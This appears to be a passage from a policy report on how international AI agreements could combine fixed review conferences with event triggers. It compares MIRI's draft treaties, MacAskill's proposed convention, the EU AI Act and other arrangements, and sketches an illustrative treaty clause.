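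The objection is strongest when a request targets a particular state. Supporters of the 2018 chemical weapons session had Syria and Russia in mind, whereas the Fukushima meeting followed a natural disaster. So how political a triggered conference becomes depends partly on whether one of the parties is to blame for the event. A capability surprise could fall between these cases, because it would have a known developer and a home government even if neither had broken any rule.

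An event trigger removes some of the implied accusation because no government has to ask for the meeting, although states may still argue over whether the event occurred. Scheduled review removes more of it because nobody has to claim that anything is wrong. However, diplomats choose the date years in advance and cannot know what else will be happening then. If one year in four is tense, at random, there is a 58% chance that at least one of three successive conferences will fall in a tense year.

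Scheduled review therefore avoids disputes over why the parties are meeting, but cannot stop them from bringing in unrelated ones, as they did at the last three NPT review conferences.

### Who gains from each design

Broad conferences favour large delegations, which can follow several committees and private consultations at once. A country with two diplomats present has to choose among them, so a single-item meeting may suit it better. But the short notice for many requested meetings works against small states. They have years to prepare for a scheduled review, whereas with only 15 or 30 days' notice they may have to adopt an ally's position. A broad agenda also gives a weak state more ways to trade its support for something it needs.

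Whoever writes the draft has a further advantage, because everyone else must argue for changes. Elbahtimy credits Viet's early draft at the 2026 NPT conference with bringing the parties closer to agreement than many had expected. States that request a conference are likely to arrive with a draft, so control of the text may pass from a chair who needs everyone's consent to a group that already knows what it wants.

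Secretariats can influence both kinds of meeting. Maurice Strong, secretary-general of the 1972 Stockholm conference, deliberately built up public interest beforehand so that governments would treat the conference as important. At a requested meeting, officials have less time but a more attentive audience. In the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Conference of the States Parties* (2018), its head told the special session that no mechanism existed to hold users of chemical weapons fully accountable, and asked members to consider the necessary funding. Members adopted the British draft the next day.

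A fixed date lets campaigners plan research, publicity and travel. Tens of thousands of people from non-governmental organisations went to Rio in 1992. Access still depends on the parties, and Elbahtimy thinks the "private plenary" in the last NPT draft of 2026 would probably have excluded civil society. Companies can plan around a fixed date too. An AI developer that feared tighter rules could hold back a model or an awkward test result until the conference ended, with the next one years away. An event-triggered review would make that harder, but the developer would enter a hurried meeting with better information than most of the governments there.

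## What review arrangements do AI agreements and proposals contain?

People who draft AI agreements have mostly borrowed the scheduled review conference from nuclear treaties, often with a shorter interval. Many have also looked for ways to change the most important limits between conferences, usually by giving a technical body that power. The strictest limits are in proposals that no government has adopted, so nobody knows how well their review clauses would work. Most instruments already in use require less of governments and have looser review arrangements.

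### Two drafts from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American nonprofit that wants governments to prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task, until people know how to build it safely. Its staff have drafted two treaties. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains the more detailed one. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform, and would require approval for runs above 10²². The ban is strict, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about four times the limit.

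An Executive Council, which at first consists only of the United States and China, governs the agreement. The Council must convene a review conference three years after the agreement enters into force and every three years after that. All parties may attend, and the conference's stated purpose is almost the same as that of NPT review conferences. However, only the Council can amend the agreement, and both members must consent. It must consider other parties' recommendations but need not adopt them.

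Scher and colleagues chose three years because AI is prone to rapid shifts, and they warn that "this period may need to be further shortened". They support this warning by citing an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability to a third each year. If that continued, about 15 months into the agreement a training run at the limit would produce a model as capable as DeepSeek-R1. By the first review conference, such a run would match one that used 27 times as much computation when the agreement began. The agreement also bans much of the research behind these gains, so the limit should weaken more slowly if the ban works.

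Scher and colleagues rely on a Coalition Technical Body, rather than conferences, to keep the limit up to date. The body can test models trained under the agreement to judge whether the limits are still appropriate, and it can change technical definitions unless a Council member vetoes the change. If waiting would pose a security risk, its Director-General can immediately change the FLOP thresholds, the boundaries of banned research, or the largest group of chips that may operate without monitoring (initially 16 Nvidia H100s or their equivalent). An emergency change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it.

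The OPCW also has 30 days to open a special session on chemical weapons, but the old rules apply during that wait. Under the MIRI draft, the new rule would apply while the two governments decided whether to keep it. Either government could end it by withholding approval, so the power is useful for buying time but unreliable for lasting change. The draft leaves unclear whether a veto could end an emergency change within the 30 days, and it has no rule against the Director-General issuing the same change again on day 31.

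The power would probably be more useful against a surprise in a declared project than in a secret one, because parties must report every training run above 10²² FLOP in advance and show inspectors the code and data. The technical body would therefore have access that treaty parties lack today. The Director-General would also have some independence. The Council, which can act only if both members agree, appoints the Director-General for four years, renewable once, so neither government could dismiss the Director-General alone, although either could block a second term.

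MIRI's other draft is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It also provides for a conference in Geneva every three years, but spreads power more widely. Any party can propose an amendment, which goes forward for consideration if a third of the parties agree and takes effect only if every party accepts it. The one-third threshold resembles the one in the Partial Test Ban Treaty, but the draft's revision article does not require anyone to convene a conference once it is met.

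The draft has two quicker ways to make changes. The new agency's secretariat can change definitions and methods if the Executive Council approves by majority vote. A proposal that the Council recommends to all the parties passes unless one of them rejects it within 90 days. The Chemical Weapons Convention has almost the same 90-day rule, but only for administrative and technical changes. Counting silence as consent prevents indifferent governments from delaying a change, though a single party can still block it by objecting.

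The majority vote matters more, because no single power could use a veto to keep an outdated threshold in place. A treaty that needs both the United States and China may not be able to adopt such a rule. Scher and colleagues argue that their agreement is more flexible because so few parties have to approve a change. That would be true while the two countries agreed, but a dispute between them could prevent any change to the limits, which apply to everyone.

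### A fixed term followed by new conditions

Finke also assumes a cap on training compute, but focuses on how governments would eventually raise it. He looked at earlier arms control and environmental treaties and found none that specifies criteria for ending the treaty once it has achieved its purpose. Most cover only early withdrawal by a state.

He recommends an agreement with an initial term of five years. During that time, the parties would set up an organisation to propose conditions for relaxing the cap. The conditions would have to cover AI systems that escape human control, catastrophic misuse, and severe social disruption. The parties would then have to agree to the conditions. If they failed to, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it.

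The model is the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which governments committed to studying the ozone layer before they agreed on any limits. Finke thinks AI is moving too fast for governments to delay limits in the same way. He would impose the cap first and postpone only the conditions for easing it. This would also let the new organisation study how safety research develops under the cap before it proposes those conditions.

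Finke has several objections to a simple time limit, although it is easy to verify and has many precedents. An expiry date does not show whether the danger has passed. Developers who expect the limits to end could spend the last months preparing for a burst of training, and the parties might have to extend the restrictions to cover those preparations. Companies and other interested groups could also concentrate their lobbying around the date. The publicity that Manulak thinks helps governments prepare for reform could therefore also help opponents of the limits.

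Finke's own recommendation would still have some of these problems, since everyone would know when the five years ended. He does not specify what would happen if the parties could agree on neither new conditions nor an extension. If the agreement lapsed, any government could end the limits by refusing every proposal. The 1899 ban on bombing from balloons had the same weakness. Finke suggests that the parties could let a chosen subset of them approve the next phase if they seemed unlikely to all agree.

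The recommendation covers only loosening the cap, which is a greater weakness for dealing with capability surprises. If a new algorithm made training under the cap much more dangerous in the second year, no clause would bring the parties together to tighten the cap. A party could withdraw on four months' notice if extraordinary events justified it, but that would remove one more country from the limits.

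Finke's four-month notice period for withdrawal matches the fastest data-centre construction so far, although the fastest schedule for a new gigawatt-scale centre was 12 months. He notes that the period might need to change if construction speeds up, and he would leave out the withdrawal clause if no country outside the agreement had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

Scher and colleagues would require a member to give 12 months' notice before withdrawing, because they worry more about a departing member than about an outsider catching up. During those 12 months, the member would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters. A short notice period makes joining less risky for each government but gives the others less time to react when one leaves.

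### A convention on the intelligence explosion

An event trigger is central to a proposal by the philosopher William MacAskill in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026). Forethought's list of his articles, *William MacAskill*, dates the proposal to 26 January 2026. Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the world should prepare for very capable AI, describes most of the series as work in progress that it does not plan to pursue further.

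The event is the start of an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI speeds up technological development about as much as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did. Governments would agree in advance on indicators such as AI benchmark scores, investment and economic data. These would only guide a panel of leading experts, who would decide whether the world had reached the threshold. MacAskill wants the threshold to be early enough that AI does not yet pose a serious risk of taking over and no country has overwhelming power, but late enough that politicians can see what is coming and AI can help them work through the options.

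The United States would promise beforehand to pause frontier AI development for one month once the panel made its decision. During that month it would host a convention to draft treaties on the problems ahead. Other countries could send delegates if they also verifiably paused and did not try to steal AI models. MacAskill expects the United States would probably still have the final say.

A pause would stop frontier development in the participating countries while delegates met, so the delegates' information would go out of date more slowly. Convening rules in arms control treaties do not stop the activity under review. Under the CFE Treaty, for example, governments could keep moving tanks while their diplomats met. The share of its lead that the leading country would lose depends on the size of that lead. If American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, as Finke assumes,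 a month's pause that China did not join would give up roughly a seventh of the lead.

MacAskill considers the objection that the convention would open too late, because if AI progress became extremely fast, the explosion might be well under way before delegates arrived. He replies that a rise over months or a few years is more likely than one over days or weeks, and that governments could agree beforehand to start the pause as soon as the panel acted. If progress were slower, he sees little harm in having called the convention. These replies address the delay after the panel's decision, but the panel could still take months to recognise the event, as METR's late finding on Anthropic shows.

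One reader objected that the panel might wrongly declare an explosion because models had passed a benchmark. The design partly guards against this by letting experts overrule the indicators, although experts can be wrong too. Calling the convention early would lose the United States a month of development and might make governments reluctant to pause again.

The same reader pointed out that the event might never come. Governments could spend years waiting for it while smaller dangers accumulated, and some might make generous promises because they never expected to have to keep them. In answer to a related objection, MacAskill says he does not intend the convention to replace earlier conferences. He thinks planning one would encourage more preparation, much as most of the work on a new constitution happens before the constitutional convention. More preparation is plausible for research groups,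 but a government that disliked regulation could still cite the future convention as a reason to do nothing now.

The agenda may be the hardest part of MacAskill's proposed one-month convention to defend. Delegates would consider limits on AI, new weapons, the protection of democracy, resources in space and the rights of digital minds. MacAskill would combine these topics because they may become urgent together and affect one another. But the protocol on blinding lasers alone took almost three weeks to finish, even though delegates had a draft before they met. A one-month convention would probably have to adopt existing texts.

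### Annual meetings, safety institutes and a standing council

In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed earlier proposals and found wide support for a regularly revised compute threshold. The suggested thresholds ranged from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued for revisions as often as "every couple of months". If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a fixed threshold would allow about 20% more effective training compute after two months and three times as much after a year.

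Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a treaty with a global compute cap, which the parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review. The conference could also discuss how the treaty was working and other security threats from AI. Reviews would be much more frequent than under MIRI's schedule, but the draft has no rule for deciding on changes when the parties disagree. A new agency would also adjust the thresholds, and the draft does not specify how its power would fit with the conference's.

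Scholefield and colleagues would let national AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models, set and revise the threshold. Developers above the threshold would have to submit to audits, and governments would have to pause development if the institutes found an unacceptable risk. An audit could therefore stop a project without a meeting of the parties. However, the proposal gives no interval for reviewing the treaty itself and no procedure for handling disagreements between institutes, which could easily arise between those of rival governments. When Scholefield and colleagues wrote, China had no official national institute, though five Chinese organisations between them did similar work.

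*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), published by the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, proposes that governments first agree on general aims in a framework convention and then negotiate protocols on particular problems. The convention would create a Conference of the Parties and a procedure for reviewing implementation, but the plan does not set a review interval.

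The plan's proposed safety protocol would sort AI systems into four tiers, from negligible to unacceptable risk. A scientific commission would continually update its assessments of different types of system, while a political council would set the boundaries between tiers and decide on amendments. Governments could then debate how much risk to accept without having to agree on how dangerous a model is. Where the evidence was uncertain, regulators would use the most cautious reasonable estimate. This is closer to the ozone treaty's standing panels than to a five-year conference. The plan does not specify the council's voting rule, but if every new tier boundary needed consensus, the process would be slower than the ozone treaty's.

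### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act is EU legislation, not a treaty, but it binds 27 countries and has an unusually detailed review timetable. Under Article 112, as adopted in 2024, the European Commission assesses each year whether the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses need to change. It must report on broader changes to the high-risk categories, transparency duties and supervision by August 2028, and on the Act as a whole by August 2029, five years after the Act entered into force. Both reports are then due every four years. The Commission can propose amendments, but the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, must pass them.

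Changing the compute threshold is quicker. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, and places extra duties on its developer, if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Article 51 requires the Commission to change this figure when technological advances, such as better algorithms or hardware, make it necessary. The Commission does so through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects within three months. Either can extend this period by another three months.

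The objection period alone makes revisions every couple of months impractical. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, it would rise by about 32% in three months and 73% in six. The procedure is still much faster than amending a treaty, and no single member state can veto the result.

The Act also has a trigger for individual models. A scientific panel of independent experts can alert the Commission's AI Office to a model that poses a concrete risk at EU level. The Commission can then designate it as a model with systemic risk, even if its training used less computation than the threshold. This lets regulators respond to a surprising model without amending the Act.

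Scholefield and colleagues found similar powers to revise thresholds in an executive order by President Biden and a California bill. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and California's governor had already vetoed the bill.

The EU's general-purpose AI code of practice, published in July 2025, shows companies how to comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act asks the AI Office to encourage updates to such codes as appropriate, particularly when new technical standards appear. The code's safety chapter has what amounts to a hybrid clause, which requires each company that signs the chapter to reassess its safety framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to believe the framework is no longer adequate. Possible reasons include a serious incident or a material change in what a model can do.

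This clause lets the company start the early review by itself, without gathering requests. But the company also decides first whether it has a reason to start one, and it may prefer to conclude that it doesn't. The yearly assessment limits how long it can wait.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, began negotiating the first binding international AI treaty in spring 2022. According to *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026), a study by the Berlin think tank GPPi, the talks took about two years and included governments from outside Europe, which can also join the treaty. ChatGPT was released during the talks. The final text covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and sets no numerical limits on AI systems.

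The convention requires each government to have "adequate transparency and oversight requirements tailored to the specific context and risks", as quoted in *The first international treaty on AI governance* (2024) by ICT4Peace, a Swiss foundation. ICT4Peace points out that governments can largely choose the measures themselves. General wording like this needs fewer updates as technology changes, as with "by whatever means" in the 1907 rule on bombardment. But it also gives a review conference fewer specific requirements to check governments against.

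The convention has no separate organisation to implement it. Hoxtell explains in another GPPi publication that a Conference of the Parties reviews implementation, makes recommendations and considers how to adapt the treaty. Article 23 requires the parties to consult periodically but sets no interval. The Council of Europe's Secretary General must convene the conference when necessary and whenever a majority of the parties or the Committee of Ministers asks. Each party must report on its activities within two years of joining and periodically after that.

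A majority of the convention's parties can require a conference, and so, unusually, can the Committee of Ministers. The Committee represents all 46 Council of Europe member states, so states that have not joined the convention could help to call one. A majority would be easy to reach at first, because the convention needs only five ratifications to enter into force, three of them from Council of Europe members. With five parties, three could require a conference, but with 50 it would take 26. Article 23 sets no deadline for opening the conference, and an amendment takes effect only after every party has accepted it.

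### Regular reports and informal understandings

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts give the dialogue a yearly summary of the evidence and can update the General Assembly up to twice a year. The assembly scheduled the first two dialogues for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The co-chairs write a summary of each dialogue, but the dialogue cannot impose obligations on governments.

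These arrangements provide regular evidence and a regular meeting, as the ozone treaty does, but they set no common limits for the meeting to adjust. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposes using the dialogue to produce more, including a global framework for evaluating frontier AI and a way to make different countries' rules work together. The center expects this to take several years, so the dialogue would not soon be able to respond to a capability surprise.

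The International AI Safety Report gives governments a summary of research on advanced AI and its risks. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it. The first edition, published in January 2025, had contributions from 33 countries, according to Scholefield and colleagues. The writers published shorter updates in October and November 2025, before the second edition in February 2026. Bengio explained that AI was changing too quickly for one report a year, because important developments sometimes took only months or weeks.

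The first update came less than nine months after the original report. The writers could shorten their own interval because they did not need rival governments to agree. The NPT's parties, by contrast, failed in 2026 to agree even on holding a conference one year earlier. However, an extra report does not oblige governments to meet or act on it.

The United States and China have also reached an understanding that has no formal procedure for reviewing whether it still suits the technology. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the two governments recorded this in statements after their meeting. A later government could reaffirm the principle at any summit, but no clause requires either side to attend one.

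### The arrangements compared

Among these arrangements, only the Council of Europe's convention explicitly lets a set fraction of its parties require a conference. MacAskill's plan is the only one with an event trigger for an international conference. Most of the others that allow quick action leave it to officials or technical experts, who can respond to a surprise without convening every government.

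| Arrangement | Interval | Trigger for earlier action | Who convenes or acts | Available decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Three years | A security risk that cannot wait | Executive Council for conferences; Director-General in an emergency | Conference assesses the agreement; Council amends it; Director-General changes limits for 30 days |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Three years | None in the revision article | The parties | Conference reviews the treaty; amendments need every party's acceptance |
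| Finke | Five years, then two if extended | None, apart from withdrawal | The parties | Conditions for raising the cap, extension or termination |
| Forethought | None | Expert panel finds that an intelligence explosion has begun | United States | Draft treaties on AI and its effects |
| Scholefield and colleagues | None given | Audit finds an unacceptable risk | National safety institutes and governments | Changes to the threshold; a pause in development |
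| Miotti and Wasil's compute-cap treaty | One year at most | None | The parties | Changes to the cap, with no decision rule given |
| Cass-Beggs and colleagues | None given | Updated risk assessments | Scientific commission advises; council decides | Risk tiers, amendments and enforcement |
| EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024 | One year for some lists; four years for the whole Act after 2029 | Technical change or an expert alert | European Commission | New thresholds or designation of a model; proposals for wider amendments |
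| EU code of practice, safety chapter | 12 months | Reason to think a company's framework is inadequate | The company | Changes to its own framework |
| Council of Europe convention | None fixed | Request from a majority of the parties or the Committee of Ministers | Secretary General | Recommendations and consideration of amendments |
| UN panel and dialogue | One year | None for the dialogue | United Nations | Co-chairs' summary, with no binding force |
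| International AI Safety Report | About one year | Important developments between editions | The report's chair and writers | Publication of evidence only |

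## How could a fixed cycle and a trigger be combined for AI?

Drafters of a hybrid clause for AI could take the regular cycle from the NPT and the short convening deadline from the CFE Treaty, whose review article already combines scheduled and triggered reviews. They would still have to decide how scheduled and early meetings affect each other, and which limits apply if a meeting ends in deadlock.

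### The parts of a hybrid clause

A maximum interval between full reviews protects the parties against changes that nobody reports. Drafters can calculate it from how much change they are willing to leave unexamined. If a measure of capability doubles every d months and the parties will accept at most M-fold growth between reviews, the maximum interval is d × log₂M months. With a doubling time of four months and a 64-fold limit, that is 24 months. Lori Bennear and Jonathan Wiener of Duke University catalogued US requirements for periodic review, and they report in The Regulatory Review's *Pursuing Periodic Review of Agency Regulation* that laws typically set the number of years without explanation.

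A false alarm wastes little time when meetings are short, so in a small agreement, a request from two parties might be enough to trigger an early meeting. An expert panel with access to company data could have the same right, in case every government that knows of an advance keeps quiet about it.

Early meetings also need an opening deadline. Thirty days would give the panel about three weeks to check a claim and delegations a week to read its report. The clause should limit the agenda to the stated cause, so that a government can't use an alleged breakthrough to reopen a quarrel over a war. Defining the cause by its effect on the limits would be better than naming a model. Otherwise, delegations meeting about one company's system could not discuss a rival's system built with the same method.

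If an early meeting resets the clock for the next full review, governments can use one to delay that review. A government that wants to avoid a full review due in January 2030 could join an ally in requesting a narrow meeting in December 2029, and put the review off until December 2031. The argument for resetting is that there may otherwise be nothing left to do at the full review. *Reexamining Regulations* (2007), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes how the US Agricultural Marketing Service completed 11 compulsory ten-year reviews from 2001 without changing a rule. In nine of them, the agency explained that it had already amended the rules many times. GAO had also found agencies unsure whether amending a rule would "restart the clock". It is safer to keep the date and let the parties shorten a full review that has little to cover.

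A limit on repeat requests protects delegations from harassment, but a simple quota can still allow too many meetings. If each of 12 parties may sign one request a year and a request takes two signatures, there could be six early meetings a year. A ban on repeat requests about the same cause would be more useful, but it needs an exception for new evidence. Otherwise, a government could use up the right to a meeting on that cause by making a weak request shortly before a real danger became clear.

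### Why convening fast is not enough

Delegates who arrive within 30 days still need to know what has happened. A treaty panel would therefore need investigators on staff, with a right to enter laboratories, before anyone requested a meeting. The US National Transportation Safety Board similarly keeps investigators ready to examine every civil aviation accident. Delegates also need the power to change limits without ratification, as the Montreal Protocol's parties can through adjustments.

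Governments and companies may also act before the meeting opens. Scher and colleagues set a timetable of hours and days for disputes in their draft agreement, hoping that parties will wait for a ruling before acting alone against a suspected violator. They concede that no agreement can stop a government from doing what it thinks its security requires. A company with a new training method has good reason to start its largest run now if it knows that a meeting in four weeks may lower the training limit.

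### What applies while the parties talk

While the parties negotiate, and if they fail to agree, the old terms may continue, temporary, tighter limits may apply, or the limits may lapse. This choice affects the bargaining because each government compares any offer with what it would get by refusing.

Suppose two countries must both agree to any new cap on training. On a scale from 0 (no training) to 10 (no limit), the leading country wants a cap of 8 and the trailing one wants 2, and each prefers caps closer to its own choice. They set the cap at 5, but a new method now lets developers achieve under that cap what used to require a cap of 7.

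| If talks fail | Effective cap | The leader would accept | The laggard would accept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old terms continue | 7 | 7 to 9 | 7 or less | Stays at 7 |
| Temporary tightening | 4 | 4 or more | 4 or less | Stays at 4 until the tightening ends |
| Limits lapse | 10 | 6 or more | Any cap | New cap between 6 and 8 |

If the old terms continue, the leader gains from every improvement in algorithms and only has to refuse to negotiate. Tightening the terms favours the laggard, because the leader then needs its consent to raise the cap. But the leader can also wait for the tightening to expire, so a short one, like the 30-day emergency power in Scher and colleagues' draft, mostly just delays the leader. A tightening with no end date would let the laggard hold the cap at 4 indefinitely, and the leader would probably refuse to sign a treaty clause that allowed this.

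If the limits are set to lapse, the laggard can hold out for a cap of 6, tighter than the effective cap under the old terms, because the leader doesn't want unlimited training either. Fear of expiry can work this way in practice. Finke recounts that the United States and Russia extended New START for five years shortly before it was due to expire. But the threat works only on governments that fear a world without limits. If the leader wanted no cap, it would let the limits lapse.

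For a full review, the old terms should probably continue. Tightening them temporarily suits an early meeting better, but only if an impartial body has first found that the danger is probably real.

### An illustrative clause

The following text is an illustration, for an imaginary agreement among 12 countries that caps the computing power used in training.

1. The parties shall open a full review within 24 months of entry into force, and within 24 months of the opening of each full review after that.
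2. An early meeting shall open within 30 days of a request by any two parties, or of a notice from the expert panel that an advance has probably made the cap much less effective.
3. The meeting shall consider only the stated cause. It shall last no more than three days unless two-thirds of the parties extend it.
4. The panel shall report on the stated cause at least seven days before the meeting opens.
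5. On a notice from the panel, the cap falls at once by the factor needed to offset the advance, up to tenfold, for 120 days. The meeting may end this reduction, or adopt a lower cap that binds every party, by a vote of two-thirds of the parties. Otherwise the earlier cap returns.
6. An early meeting does not change the date of the next full review, and it may not raise the cap above its earlier level.
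7. No party may request another meeting on the same cause within 12 months unless the panel finds significant new evidence.

### Three invented cases

Suppose the agreement enters into force on 1 January 2028. With only a three-year cycle, the first review would open in January 2031. With only a trigger, any two parties could call a meeting within 30 days, but there would be no regular reviews, panel, temporary tightening or limit on repeat requests.

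In the first case, a company discovers on 10 March 2029 how to train models with an eighth of the usual computation. Inspectors find out, and the panel gives notice on 12 April. In the second, many small improvements from January 2028 onwards cut the computation needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. No government thinks any of them worth a meeting until a serious accident on 1 July 2032. In the third, two governments claim on 3 September 2030 that a foreign company's next model relies on a dangerous breakthrough. They know the evidence is weak, but their own companies are losing customers to the foreign one and they hope to delay the model's release.

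| Case | Illustrative clause | Three-year cycle | Pure trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden jump | Cap falls on 12 April 2029; meeting by 12 May | January 2031 | By 12 May 2029, if two governments learn of the method and ask on 12 April |
| Slow drift | January 2030, after a ninefold gain in efficiency | January 2031, after a 27-fold gain | By 31 July 2032, after a gain of about 150-fold |
| False alarm | By 3 October 2030, for three days, with the cap unchanged | No extra meeting; the complaint waits until January 2031 | By 3 October 2030, and again whenever the two governments ask |

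After the sudden jump, the clause restores the cap's original effect 33 days after the discovery. A pure trigger could bring the parties together on the same day, but the company could keep using its method under the old cap for another month. The clause does not guarantee that the restored effect will last. If only seven of the 12 parties voted for a lower cap, one short of two-thirds, the old cap would return on 10 August and apply at least until the full review in January 2030.

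The timing also depends on how quickly the panel detects the new method. If detection took 13 months, as long as METR took to publish its findings on Anthropic's faster pace, the panel would give notice in April 2030, three months after a full review had been held without knowledge of the method. The early meeting would still open about eight months before the first conference of the three-year cycle.

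The pure trigger does worst in the slow-drift scenario. The clause beats the three-year cycle here only because its interval is shorter, so a pure two-year cycle would do just as well. Drafters could improve on both by letting the panel add up small changes. If a combined fivefold gain were enough for a notice, the panel could give one in mid-2029.

The three-year cycle handles the false alarm best, because nothing happens until the next review. Under the clause, the panel would report by 26 September that the evidence was weak, and 12 delegations would lose three days each. The rival might still lose customers while under suspicion, which could be all the two governments wanted. A panel that wrongly confirmed the alarm would do more harm, since the cap could fall for up to 120 days. The power to tighten the cap therefore makes the choice of experts much more contentious than it would be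 for an advisory body.

### How planned reviews have worked in the United States

Domestic regulators have more experience of combining fixed reviews with new evidence. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, examined 32 American initiatives to revisit existing rules, most of them on health, safety or the environment. They counted an initiative as planned adaptation if officials had committed in advance to reassessing a rule and made a systematic effort to gather new facts for that purpose.

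Only five of the 32 cases qualified. The researchers excluded more than half because they could not confirm that officials had followed through or made substantive changes. These included six promises to review rules every two, three or five years. In other cases, officials changed rules without learning anything new, or did not act on what they learned. For example, the highway safety agency published a series of studies on the effects of its rules, but its staff knew of no rule that had changed as a result.

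The most developed of the five programmes covers air quality. The U.S. Code required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its national standards by the end of 1980 and every five years after that. According to GAO's *Air Quality Standards* (1986), the agency reviewed and updated only one of the six standards by the first deadline and finished two others four years late. Some later reviews began only after lawsuits. In December 2020, EPA decided to keep the ozone standard unchanged and announced that it had met the five-year deadline for the second time in the law's history (EPA 2020).

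The late reviews still led officials to tighten some standards and relax others. Officials also changed what they measured. The rule on airborne particles first covered all suspended particles, then those under 10 micrometres, and later those under 2.5, as studies linked smaller particles more strongly to illness. Congress had paid for a ten-year research programme aimed at the coming reviews. An AI agreement could also need the freedom to change what it measures, because computing power may stop being a good measure of danger.

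GAO's evidence gives only limited support for preferring triggers to schedules. Nine agencies reported more than 1,300 reviews between 2001 and 2006. Compulsory reviews most often led to no change, while discretionary reviews, often carried out after a petition or a change in technology, led to action more often. Of 64 changes to existing rules that the EPA listed in December 2006, it attributed 63 to its own discretion. But for discretionary reviews, agencies naturally choose rules they already suspect need changing. They also often left these reviews undocumented, so GAO could not calculate how often they led to changes. A compulsory review may also lead to little change because an earlier discretionary one has already fixed the problem.

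Success seems to depend on clear duties and independent evidence. Bennear and Wiener concluded from interviews with agency staff that reviews are more likely to happen when a law sets a definite interval instead of asking for review "periodically", and when staff monitor the evidence continuously. In all five cases studied by McCray and colleagues, the people who assessed the evidence were separate from those who decided whether to change the rule. That separation is less common elsewhere. *Institutional Roles and Goals for Retrospective Regulatory Analysis* (Bennear and Wiener, 2021) found that the US government almost always asks the agency that issued a rule to review it. Kenneth Oye told a conference, summarised in IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2016), that regulators often need clearly defined trigger events before the public will accept reform.

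### Why treaties are harder

These findings apply only partly to treaties. McCray and colleagues found their cases partly by asking lawyers and officials for suggestions, so the 32 cases are not a random sample. They mention the Montreal Protocol and the whaling convention as examples of planned adaptation but did not study either.

A domestic regulator is also subject to the courts. In June 2026, a federal appeals court unanimously refused the EPA's request to strike down its own 2024 limit on soot (Daly, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump EPA bid to abandon rule restricting deadly soot*). Jenner & Block had explained in *NAAQS* (2026) that striking it down would bring back the 2012 limits, so the old terms were the default there too. A month later, another court ordered the agency to identify, by 6 February 2027, the areas that exceed the 2024 limit, according to the Center for Biological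 Diversity's *Court Orders EPA to Implement National Soot Standard* (2026).

Usually no court can force a government to act when it misses a treaty deadline. Finke notes that seven months after the due date, only 57 of the Paris Agreement's 194 parties had submitted their new climate plans. A government can also withdraw from a treaty it dislikes, whereas a factory cannot withdraw from the Clean Air Act. The American record supports fixed dates and independent experts, but for these reasons they would probably work less well between rival powers.

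### Meeting fatigue, weaker commitment and looser limits

Frequent meetings would strain small foreign ministries. All nine agencies in GAO's study named lack of time and staff as the most serious barriers to review, and some said annual or two-year cycles left too little time to observe the effects of the last change. A crisis can also draw staff away from reviews. After fatal mining accidents in 2006, the US mine safety agency carried out fewer reviews because its staff were busy with the new law that followed.

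Meetings under the illustrative clause need not take more time than the NPT's 50 working days every five years. If each full review lasted ten days, reviews would take an average of 25 days over five years, and eight three-day early meetings would bring the total to 49. Eight extra trips at short notice would still be hard for a delegation of two, so the agreement should pay for travel and allow remote attendance.

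In a simple model, the best interval between reviews depends on how much each review costs. If a review costs c, and the harm per unit of time from outdated terms starts at zero after each review and grows at a constant rate r, then with an interval of T the review costs and harm together average c/T + rT/2 per unit of time. This total is lowest when T = √(2c/r), so cutting the cost of a review to a quarter justifies holding reviews twice as often.

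Governments and companies may also take limits less seriously if the terms are always open to change. McCray and colleagues found some merit in this worry, since it may seem unfair to enforce a rule that officials might soon soften. Companies also need stable rules to plan investment, and a cap that can fall tenfold overnight would make a large data centre a riskier purchase. Drafters can reduce these problems by opening only the numerical limits to quick change and leaving the basic obligations to formal amendment. But a permanent rule gives people little reason to fund research on a question that officials regard as closed. It may also become so outdated that a crisis forces an abrupt overhaul, which is harder to plan for than a review with a known date.

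Governments could also use reviews to loosen limits for reasons that have little to do with safety. When the United States set fuel-economy targets for cars in 2012, it planned a review for 2017. By 2016, oil prices had fallen so far that the original economic case for the targets was in doubt. Companies, by contrast, tend to fear that any changes to rules will only make the rules stricter.

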